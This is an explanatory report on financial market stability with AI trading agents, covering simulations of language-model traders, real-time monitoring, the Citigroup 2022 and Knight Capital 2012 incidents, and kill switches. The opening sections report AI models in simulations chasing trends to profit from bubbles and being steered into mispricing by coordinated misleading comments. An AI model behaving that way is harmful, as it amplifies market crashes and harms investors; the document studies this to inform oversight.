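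Saxena and colleagues' market had six traders and ran for 50 periods. In each period, the traders predicted the next price and earned more for accurate predictions. The current price was their average prediction plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. The asset's underlying value was 60, but if everyone predicted 300, the price became 289, so a shared overestimate proved nearly correct. The study counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Human traders had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

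When all six traders used the same model, four of the 15 models formed a bubble in every run and a fifth model did so in 40% of runs. Three stayed at or very near 60, and the other seven formed no bubbles but mostly made biased predictions. Some of the most capable models were among the steadiest.

The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of them formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in 26 of 50 runs. The runs differed only in their random numbers. In some runs, the price was calm for the first 25 periods before a bubble formed.

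Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted exactly 60 throughout when it traded only with copies of itself. Placed among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles, it soon began predicting what the others would predict instead. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles rose and burst faster than with six copies of Qwen. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously. It earned less and slowed the bubbles.

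A firm that tested Gemini in a market of Gemini copies would have seen it never stray from the correct price, and would have approved it. The test would have been accurate but a poor guide to a market full of trend-followers.

### The same news and the same mistake

Shared information can make traders act alike even if none of them watches the others. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this with seven language models and 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, then compared what was left across models.

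Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a market in which every firm uses a different supplier might still have the problem. Adding more traders helps only up to a point:

**variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²**

Here N is the number of models, σ² is the variance of one model's remainder, and ρ is the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and 0.010 for the second term. The variance of the average would be 0.0002 for 100 independent models, compared with about 0.0101 for 100 models as correlated as these.

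The paper's statistics overstate how certain the link with capability is. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may also respond more randomly, which would lower their correlation with any other model. The remainders include sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, so some of the similarity may come from models responding correctly to the same information.

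The team also simulated a market in which the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced noise traders, the price followed the value more closely. The models' similar behavior was useful in this case because they valued the asset correctly.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up only of language models, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times those in a market of noise traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

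This test was extreme because every comment was an instruction to trade on the lower figure, while real news usually contains some disagreement. The test also doesn't fully establish the claim in the paper's title. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, placed the least accurate orders, but three models are too few to show that capability was the reason.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as herding. Hansen and Lee say a trader herds if it ignores its private information and follows the market. Ross and colleagues measure whether models respond alike to the same information. If a thousand agents read the same false report and each acts on its own reading, they may all sell at once without herding in Hansen and Lee's sense.

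The studies also differed in the information they gave traders. Hansen and Lee's traders had private signals that often disagreed, so traders who trusted their signals traded differently from one another. Ross and colleagues gave all their agents the same comments, so the agents' mistakes coincided. The reassuring result therefore applies best where firms have different sources of information, and the worrying one applies where they share a news feed.

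The behavior of AI trading agents also depends on their prompts. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, changed the size of simulated bubbles by changing agents' prompts, and Hansen and Lee produced both very little herding and a lot of it with the same models. A claim that a model does or doesn't herd therefore means little without the prompt, and firms keep their prompts as secret as their rules.

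Finally, the programs in these experiments make decisions in different ways. A Q-learning program chooses what worked in the past, so thousands of rounds in the same environment can lead several programs to the same habit. A language model may be making the decision for the first time, so its copies can disagree, as Anand and colleagues found, unless something in the prompt leads them all to the same reasoning.

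### From a simulation to a real market

Simulations can show that something is possible, and sometimes why it happens. Dou and colleagues showed that programs can reach the same result as a cartel without communicating. Saxena and colleagues found that the bubbles in their simulation disappeared when they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning and kept everything else the same, a test nobody could run on a stock exchange.

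But we can't use a simulation to estimate how often such things happen in real markets, because the researchers choose the mix of traders and how easily the price moves. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation has one asset and simplified liquidity, and that the effects could be larger or smaller in real markets. Saxena's traders make 50 predictions each, and Anand's investors decide whether to leave a fund, but the rounds in both studies don't correspond to a number of seconds, so we can't infer how quickly a real cascade would develop.

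Goldstein is more confident. He argues that people may behave differently because they are in a laboratory, but that experiments with AI avoid this problem because the programs cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is reasonable for Q-learning, although a program may learn different behavior in a real market, where conditions change. It is less convincing for language models, which were trained on a great deal of economics writing. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the equation that set the price in Saxena and colleagues' market, though nobody had given it that equation.

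Central banks are building a simulation of their own. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, announced the work on 4 June in *Project Logos* (2026). With the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, it will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the managers' decisions more or less alike.

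The BIS project poster lists a proof of concept and a report as planned outputs, but neither the poster nor the announcement contains findings. One listed aim is to explore how interventions change the agents' behaviour, which could help operators. However, the project concerns how managers divide money among investments, which is usually a much slower decision than those in a fast cascade.

Real crashes would be better evidence, but they would be difficult to attribute to AI agents from market data alone. A trade record can show which account sold, but not whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model made the decision. To find out, investigators would need the firms' own logs, including prompts and model versions. Hansen and Lee also considered it too early to study the effects of generative AI on whole markets, because firms had only begun to adopt it.

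## What monitoring shows operators while it happens

An operator who wants to intervene during a crash has only the information on her screen at that moment, which covers her own firm's trading much better than the rest of the market. Investigators can later take several months to reconstruct the crash from firms' logs.

### From the data feed to the screen

A trading firm's monitoring system combines two streams of information. Exchanges send market data, which are the prices and sizes of current orders and recent trades. The firm's own programs report every order they send and every reply they receive. The system adds these up and keeps refreshing a few totals:

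- positions, or how much the firm holds of each share or contract
- order rates, or how many orders, changes and cancellations each program sends per second
- profit and loss
- rejected orders, which an exchange or the firm's own pre-trade controls turned away

Order rates, positions and rejection counts help operators detect different faults. A program stuck in a loop shows up first in its order rate, even if none of its orders trade. A program that sells when it should buy may have a normal order rate but a fast-growing position. A burst of rejections often means that a program keeps repeating a mistake, which won't show up in its position because rejected orders never trade.

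Profit and loss is the figure most likely to mislead during a cascade, because systems commonly value holdings at the latest price. Suppose a market maker bought 10,000 shares at $50.00 and the last trade was at $49.80. Her screen shows a $2,000 loss. But if the only remaining offers to buy are for 800 shares at $49.80 and 9,200 at $48.00, she would lose $18,560 by selling everything.

These totals pass through the firm's software, so if the software records its trades incorrectly, the screen is wrong too. Many exchanges therefore offer a drop copy, a separate feed that repeats each of the firm's trades as the exchange recorded it. If a program's log shows 400 shares sold and the drop copy shows 40,000, the risk officer knows something is badly wrong before anyone has found the cause.

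### The five-second rule

European law requires much of this monitoring. Under RTS 6, the technical standard that also requires kill switches, firms must watch all their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control team that does not report to that trader must watch it. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and it must also alert staff when one of the firm's algorithms triggers an exchange's circuit breaker.

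The UK kept the standard when it left the European Union, and the British text, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), has the same five-second limit. The FCA is consulting until 6 November 2026 on removing short-selling flags from the standard's record-keeping requirements, but the National Law Review's summary, *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*, mentions no change to real-time monitoring.

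The five-second limit applies only to the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner," but the standard sets no specific time for reading, understanding or acting on the alert. Even the alert can be late for a fast cascade, because the fastest programs can react to one another thousands of times in five seconds.

Firms must also compare their own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time if those records arrive in real time. But a firm's surveillance system has until the start of the next trading day to produce alerts about possible market manipulation, or until the end of that day if people do part of the work. A broker whose client spoofed as Sarao did could therefore comply with the rule without learning of the spoofing until the next morning.

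Monitoring systems can also fall behind when markets are busiest. Each year, firms must test their systems and controls with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. After a quiet half-year, a day like 6 May 2010, when volume rose nearly tenfold, could exceed the level tested.

### What exchanges and regulators see

Trading venues must also monitor their own capacity and their members' orders, both member by member and in total, under the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*. They must look for concentrated flows of orders that could threaten the market, and their alerts must also appear within five seconds. According to the FCA's text, alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective.

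An exchange can notice within seconds that one member is suddenly sending a great many sell orders, but the exchange's supervisors have to phone someone to find out how much that member still has to sell. The British standard requires trading firms to make sure exchanges and regulators can reach their monitoring staff at all times, and to test the phone numbers and other channels periodically.

Regulators mostly receive their data after the event. The FCA combines data from market participants to look for insider dealing and market manipulation, and much of it arrives after the trading day. Under the transitional arrangements that the National Law Review describes for 2028, a firm could report a trade from Friday 31 March on or after Monday 3 April. Regulators can use such data to investigate, but it arrives too late for them to intervene.

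Public data don't fill the gap. In July 2026 the FCA acknowledged that getting a complete picture of trading in UK shares can be complicated and expensive. It plans to introduce a consolidated tape, which combines trading information from across the market in one source, within 18 months. Meanwhile, it has launched a tool that shows overall activity each day. The tape should make it easier to see that the whole market is falling, but it won't show the parent orders behind the trades.

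### Citigroup's order for $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a mistake at Citigroup's London trading firm tested several layers of monitoring at once. That day was a public holiday in the UK, so trading across Europe was thin. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the event almost minute by minute. The Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large trading firms.

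A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 sell orders totaling $444 billion.

The trader checked the basket's size using only one figure, its value at a reference price. The feed that supplied this price was down, and the system had filled in −1 instead. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Several other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

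At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five concerned hard blocks, and the trader could override the rest with one click. At the bottom of the list was a warning about the basket's total value, which was far over its $100 million soft limit. Because the price was missing, the message showed only that the system could not find the value. The trader clicked to override. A final box showed the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

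| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The execution algorithm limited the damage further because it was spreading the sales over the rest of the day. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none.

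Another control in the trading system had become too loose. It suspended an order once the share's price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in the volatile markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders.

### Fourteen minutes with the alerts on a screen

The team that normally watched the firm's internal orders was on leave that morning and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the system sent that desk 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The alerts appeared almost as soon as the orders did, so a stricter deadline for sending them would not have helped.

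The covering desk did not escalate the alerts. When European prices fell, its staff called other trading desks, searched the newswires and answered clients' questions. They did not initially connect the fall with a Citigroup order. A separate team watched for disorderly markets, but its system had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

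The trader found the error by chance. At 09:07, while checking a junior colleague's work, the trader opened a risk screen, expecting a net holding of about $1.1 billion. It showed a rapidly growing short position of $800 million, meaning that the firm had sold more than it held. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

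It took more than ten minutes for anyone to notice the problem, and then about three and a half minutes to diagnose and stop it. The diagnosis was quick partly because the person who looked at the screen was the one who had entered the order. Traders could also cancel their own orders, so there was no delay in getting permission.

By then the worst of the fall was probably over. An index of continental European shares dropped just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Five-Minute ‘Flash Crash’ in Nordic Equity Markets Jolts Europe*. Less than two hours later it was down only 1.2%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022). BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that about €378 million of shares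 changed hands on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges in the eight minutes around the crash, roughly five times the average.

The exchange could see that prices had fallen but not why. In Reuters' *Nasdaq Nordic says investigating price movements after flash crash* (2022), a spokesperson said that Nasdaq had found no sign of errors in its own systems and was asking market participants for the reason. *Citi behind trade that caused brief European share plunge* (Jacobsen, Skydsgaard and Cruise, 2022) cites a source who said the mistake involved a calculation for a Nasdaq index of Swedish companies. Regulators later gave a different account, in which the trader had entered a basket based on an index covering 13 European countries.

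Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million according to the Bank of England. Both regulators reduced their fines by 30% because the firm settled.

Reading 284 alerts at two seconds each takes nine and a half minutes, so more alerts would not have helped the covering desk. All 284 came from one desk and one trader, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that this was visible in the monitoring system. A single line reading "one trader, 284 sell orders, $189 billion" would have been much harder to ignore.

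The firm had had a related problem four years earlier, in May 2018, when its staff dealt with alerts one after another because the system did not rank them by size or urgency. A client wanted to move a large holding from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split up the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but didn't see the alert about the sale until the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. An internal review concluded that the system should rank alerts by value.

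### Why people stop trusting alarms

The notices do not give the number of alerts the covering desk's staff saw on an ordinary morning, so it is hard to judge how much the desk was to blame. If nearly all of those alerts were harmless, staff might have got used to ignoring them. Alarms for rare events have this problem even when they are technically very good.

An alarm that checks one US share for signs of a cascade every minute the market is open would make about 97,500 checks a year (390 minutes a day on about 250 days). If a cascade starts in five of those minutes, and the alarm catches 99% of cascades but also goes off in 0.1% of the other minutes, it would produce about five true alarms and 98 false ones in an average year. When it goes off, the chance that a cascade has started is therefore less than 5%.

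That is for each share. A desk that watches 500 shares would get nearly 49,000 false alarms a year, or one every two minutes.

Better detection would hardly change this, because even an alarm that caught every cascade would add only one true alarm per share every 20 years. To make half the alarms genuine, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.005%. The simplest way is to raise the threshold, but then the alarm goes off later or misses some cascades.

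A firm can also reduce false alarms by requiring two signals at once, such as a sharp price move and a shrinking order book. If each signal gave false alarms in 0.1% of minutes and the two were independent, both would give one in the same minute about once in a million minutes, or once every ten years for each share. They are not independent, because ordinary news also moves prices and makes market makers withdraw. The real improvement would therefore be smaller, and the firm would have to measure it on its own data.

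With about 20 false alarms for every true one, an alarm means about a 5% chance of a cascade. Halting at every alarm is still worthwhile if stopping a cascade saves more than 20 times what an unnecessary halt costs. That may well be true for a fund's execution algorithm, but it is less likely for a market maker, which loses business whenever it stops. The same alarm could reasonably trigger an automatic pause at the fund and a phone call at the market maker.

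### A warning from the order flow

An alarm that came an hour before a crash would be more manageable because staff would have time to check it. The best-known attempt to build one is VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), which Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara set out in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-Frequency World* (2012). They reasoned that market makers lose money when better-informed traders all buy or all sell, and may withdraw if this continues. A strong imbalance between buying and selling could therefore warn that liquidity is about to disappear.

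The calculation divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time:

**VPIN = Σ |buy volume − sell volume| / (n × V)**

Here V is the volume in each bucket, and the sum covers the latest n buckets. A common choice is 50 buckets, each holding a fiftieth of an average day's volume. A trade counts as buy or sell volume depending on whether an impatient buyer or an impatient seller started it.

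If buyers started 24,000 of the 40,000 contracts in a bucket and sellers started 16,000, the imbalance is 8,000, or 0.2 of the bucket. If sellers started 34,000 and buyers 6,000, the imbalance is 0.7 of the bucket. VPIN is the average over 50 buckets, so if all of them are at 0.2, VPIN is 0.2. One bucket at 0.7 raises it only to 0.21, and ten raise it to 0.30. VPIN reacts slowly to a single burst of selling, although buckets fill faster when trading is heavy.

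Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN was unusually high before the Flash Crash and argued that it could have served as a warning. Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), finding that VPIN peaked after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly. They argued that most of its apparent predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading intensity, which operators can see without calculating VPIN.

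Much of the dispute is about how to tell buying from selling. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so researchers have to infer which side started it. Easley and colleagues estimated this from price changes over short intervals. When Andersen and Bondarenko classified trades one at a time, the measure behaved in the opposite way. Easley and colleagues replied the same year, rejecting the criticism.

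For operators, the critics have the stronger case. A firm can't safely use a warning to trigger a halt if the warning reverses when analysts change how they classify trades. A single crash also can't show how often the same reading would have come before an uneventful afternoon. There was also a plainer sign of danger on 6 May 2010. By 2:30, standing offers to buy the E-mini had fallen by more than half, and anyone with the exchange's data could have added them up.

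### A warning one month ahead

*Algorithmic Monitoring* (Schmitt, 2026) describes a slower warning, an index that uses machine learning to estimate the probability that the next month will be stressful for US shares. A month counts as stressful if the market loses at least 5%, or if its volatility reaches a level that only about a tenth of earlier months had reached.

The model uses ten statistics about the current month, including how much individual shares' returns differ, what fraction of shares move by 5% or more in a day, and how heavily people trade. It is a logistic regression that drops inputs of little value, so a person can read it. Each month, Schmitt refits it with only the data that would have been available then. He calls this design real-time because it avoids hindsight, not because it can follow a crash as it happens.

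The model was tested on 239 months from 2005 to 2024, 38 of them stressful. When one stressful and one calm month are picked at random, it gives the stressful month a higher probability of stress 80% of the time. A simple benchmark using only the previous month's return and volatility does so 75% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.376), so the model may be no better than the benchmark. Random forests and boosted trees, which are more flexible but harder to interpret, did not beat the model.

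When the model forecast a probability of stress of 40% or more, stress followed in 14 of 27 months (52%). Its forecasts for those 27 months averaged 70%, so it overestimated the risk when a firm would pay most attention. The other 24 stressful months followed forecasts below 40%.

A monthly probability can't help an operator decide whether to stop a program at 2:45 in the afternoon, but it could help with slower decisions, such as when to review a control's thresholds. Citigroup loosened its price-move control when markets became volatile in 2020 and left it that way for more than two years. Marked changes in the monthly probability would give a firm a regular reason to review such settings, although calendar reminders would serve the same purpose without false alarms.

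### Which questions the screen answers in time

Monitoring is better at showing an operator what her own firm's system is doing than at answering the other three questions she might ask. It can show this within seconds if the data are sound and someone is looking at the right screen. The Citigroup trader recognised the unintended sales as soon as the risk screen was open, but nobody else had acted on the alerts in the previous ten minutes.

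Monitoring seldom explains why a system is behaving a certain way. It can reveal a typing error or a broken data feed, but to find out why a neural network's forecast has jumped, the operator needs slower methods of explaining the model.

Monitoring helps operators predict what comes next only when the program has a fixed plan. At 09:07, Citigroup's system held the remaining orders and a schedule for selling them over the rest of the day. These were a good guide to the firm's own sales, but not to how other firms' programs would react to them.

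An operator can see which orders would disappear if she stopped the system and what her firm would still hold, but not how many other buyers are about to leave the market. This hardly matters when the problem is a mistaken sell order. The trader at Citigroup could see that an unplanned short position of $800 million had to stop growing, even without knowing what had happened in Stockholm.

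## How one firm's trading is stopped

Citigroup's trader stopped the mistaken sale by hand, using the system that had created it. Manual intervention works only if somebody recognises the problem and has access to the right screen. Firms, brokers and exchanges therefore put several other controls between a program and the market.

### From the program to the exchange

The first limits are inside the trading program. Before a firm starts using an algorithm, RTS 6 requires it to limit how many instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and how many venues it uses. The standard also requires a throttle that disables the trading system after a strategy has repeated a set number of times. The system then stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

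ESMA also expects firms to add up an algorithm's child orders and compare the total with the parent order. If a fund wants to sell 500,000 shares in pieces of 400, the check should reject the 1,251st piece, even if a bug keeps the program from recording any of its sales.

A limit written into a faulty program may be faulty too, so a separate check outside the program helps. Many trading firms reach an exchange through a broker's connection. Under RTS 6, a client's orders must always pass through the broker's own pre-trade controls, and only the broker may change the limits. But these controls reject only orders that break a limit. Earlier orders stay in the order book, and the program can keep sending smaller ones.

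A message limit catches a program that sends thousands of small orders, each of which would pass the other checks. But cancellations are also messages, so if a program uses up its allowance of 1,000 messages a second on new orders, a crude limit would also reject the firm's attempts to cancel them. A better design blocks new orders and lets cancellations through.

If a firm loses its connection to an exchange, it can't cancel its orders, so many exchanges offer cancellation on disconnect. The firm's computer sends a short signal at regular intervals, and when the signals stop, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders. If the computer signals once a second and the exchange acts after three missed signals, orders at old prices stay in the book for about three seconds. This protects a firm whose computer has crashed, but it doesn't stop a faulty program that is still connected.

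Article 12 of RTS 6 (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) requires a firm to have a kill switch, meaning that it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single button, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. To withdraw a subset, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order.

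The firm decides who may use the switch and writes a policy for it. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the switch or be able at all times to reach somebody who does. Article 12 covers only cancelling orders, and a separate article covers shutting down the program. A useful kill switch does both, because a program that is still running may send the cancelled orders again.

Finally, an exchange can usually cancel a member's orders and suspend its access, either at the member's request or on its own initiative. This works even when the member's software has stopped responding, but the exchange's supervisors will often want to phone the member first.

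The speeds in the table are rough, and those for people assume that somebody is already at a screen.

| Control | Trigger | Who acts | Speed | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit inside the program | A preset count, size or position | Nobody, though a person restarts it | Immediate | Positions, and perhaps open orders |
| Broker's pre-trade control | An order that breaks a limit | Nobody | Before the order leaves | Positions, earlier orders and a running program |
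| Message limit | Too many messages in a set period | Nobody | Within that period | Positions, and orders the firm may be unable to cancel |
| Cancellation on disconnect | Missing signals from the firm | Nobody | Often seconds | Positions |
| Firm's kill switch | A person's decision or an automatic rule | Trader, risk officer or compliance staff | Seconds to minutes for a person | Positions and unfinished hedges |
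| Exchange's kill switch | The firm's request or the exchange's decision | Exchange supervisors | Probably minutes | Positions and unfinished hedges |

None of these controls reverses a trade. A firm that stops late still owns whatever its program bought.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2012. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, one of its programs made trades that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the morning in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

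The program was a router called SMARS, which took in parent orders and sent child orders to trading venues. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would not stop when a parent order was complete, but this did no harm while the function was switched off.

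In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the order marker that had once activated it. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the eight SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

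When the market opened, the marker started the new programme on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg sent child orders without stopping, even though another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and a short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

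Staff could have found the problem before any of this happened. Starting at 8:01, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

At 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. Several systems fed this account, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from. Their monitoring tool displayed positions without the limits that applied to them and raised no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when volume was high, so some of its figures that morning were wrong.

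Knight had no procedure for this kind of emergency and relied mainly on its technology staff, who searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, a natural first thing to try when a system fails on the day its code changes. But the new code was the only thing stopping those servers from running Power Peg, so incoming orders then activated the old function there too. The SEC does not say when this happened, so we can't tell how much of the loss it caused.

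### What Knight needed to understand, and what it didn't

Better understanding would have helped most before 9:30. The router's first e-mail arrived 89 minutes earlier, which gave staff time to ask why it referred to a function the firm had stopped using nine years before. Comparing the eight servers would then have revealed the missing code. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the event by including these e-mails in its monitoring, or by having a second technician check the installation.

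Diagnosing the fault became much more expensive after 9:30, when the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. A correct diagnosis would have prevented the harmful repair, but staff could have disconnected SMARS without knowing about Power Peg. They only needed to know that the unwanted trades came from SMARS, which carried roughly 1% of US share trading. Without that knowledge, the safe choice was to disconnect the whole firm, a much harder decision for a broker with a tenth of the market. Knight also had no clear guidance on when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system.

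An automatic limit would not have required anyone to diagnose the problem. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales, reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. The figures below assume that the positions grew at a steady rate and that losses were proportional to their size.

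| Limit on the account | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None that blocked orders | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The positions probably grew more slowly before the failed repair than after it, so they would have taken somewhat longer to reach the early limits. Even so, a limit set 50 times too high would have prevented most of the loss.

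A limit on the difference between Knight's purchases and short sales would have acted slowly, though, because the two nearly cancelled out. The difference was only $350 million, and a $100 million limit on it would have taken almost 13 minutes to act.

A limit on the whole firm could also have blocked Knight's other business, including any orders to sell the unwanted shares. A check on only the SMARS router would have been less disruptive. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it, which would have shown that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones.

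One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million because a market-making desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

An automatic limit would have stopped Knight's router, though staff still would not have known why it had failed. If they had raised the limit and restarted the router without fixing the fault, Power Peg would have started again. But with the router stopped, they could have looked for the cause without losing millions of dollars a minute.

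### What the law requires

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with access to an exchange needs controls that reject an order if:

- it would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold
- its price or size is outside set limits, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
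- it appears to be a duplicate

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. The SEC (2013) announced the first enforcement action under the rule, in which Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost in 45 minutes.

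The American rule requires brokers to reject bad orders before they reach the market, but it does not mention a kill switch. Article 12 of the European standard covers withdrawing orders that are already in the market. European firms need both kinds of control, because Article 15 also requires pre-trade controls.

They also have to reconcile two duties that can conflict. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel its orders immediately, while Article 14 requires it to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. If a market maker supplies half of the offers to buy a share, withdrawing them all at once may cause disorder. In its 2017 answer, ESMA suggests "adequate and gradual procedures" around the switch, but still expects a firm to be able to withdraw everything immediately with a single decision. The firm therefore has to choose between gradual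 and immediate withdrawal, and it would do better to make that choice in its policy than during a cascade.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that all ten firms reviewed had adequate pre-trade controls, and most had adjusted them to the type of algorithm and what it traded. The weaknesses were mainly organisational. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal statements, to make sure they fixed their shortcomings.

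The firms introduced new algorithms slowly, often starting with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. This is good practice, but Knight had also installed its code in stages, so a gradual launch helps only if somebody checks each stage.

The published review has no findings on kill switches, so it doesn't show how quickly the ten firms could have stopped trading. A supervisor could find out by asking a firm, without warning, to use its switch in a test environment and timing how long trading takes to stop.

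The Nordic crash caused by Citigroup's order prompted European supervisors to run a joint exercise in 2024, which led to ESMA's 2026 briefing. The exercise found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA now expects firms to test these controls before use and after major market changes, and to record how often each one blocks an order. It also says traders must not get round a block by splitting the order. The briefing says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including a change to a kill switch's logic.

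Some brokers in the United States still have trouble choosing the limits. *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary on the website FindKnowDo, reports that FINRA found firms with unreasonable capital and credit thresholds. A threshold far above a firm's normal trading may satisfy a checklist but still allow a ruinous loss.

### The cost of a halt

Stopping Knight's router early would have cost little compared with letting it run. For a market maker with unfinished trades, the choice is harder.

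Suppose a market maker has just bought $2 million of shares, 40,000 at $50 each. It plans to resell them for two cents more per share, a profit of $800. Meanwhile, to protect itself against a general fall in the market, it is using a program to sell $2 million of index futures. When the program has sold $1 million of them, somebody presses the kill switch, which cancels the remaining futures orders. The market then falls by 3% before anyone can trade by hand.

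| When the kill switch takes effect | Shares | Futures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the firm sells any futures | −$60,000 | $0 | −$60,000 |
| Halfway through the hedge | −$60,000 | +$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| After the full hedge | −$60,000 | +$60,000 | $0 |

The half-finished hedge costs the firm $30,000, more than 37 times the profit it had hoped to make. If the market had risen by 3%, the firm would have gained $30,000, but it had not meant to bet on the market. During a cascade, that accidental bet also has poor odds.

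One remedy is a switch that stops the firm from taking new positions but still lets it hedge existing ones. Finishing the hedge by selling the other $1 million of futures at a price 0.2% lower would cost only $2,000. But this is safe only if the hedging program is working properly, because the switch would let a faulty one go on doing damage. An operator therefore needs to know which program has failed, even if she doesn't know why.

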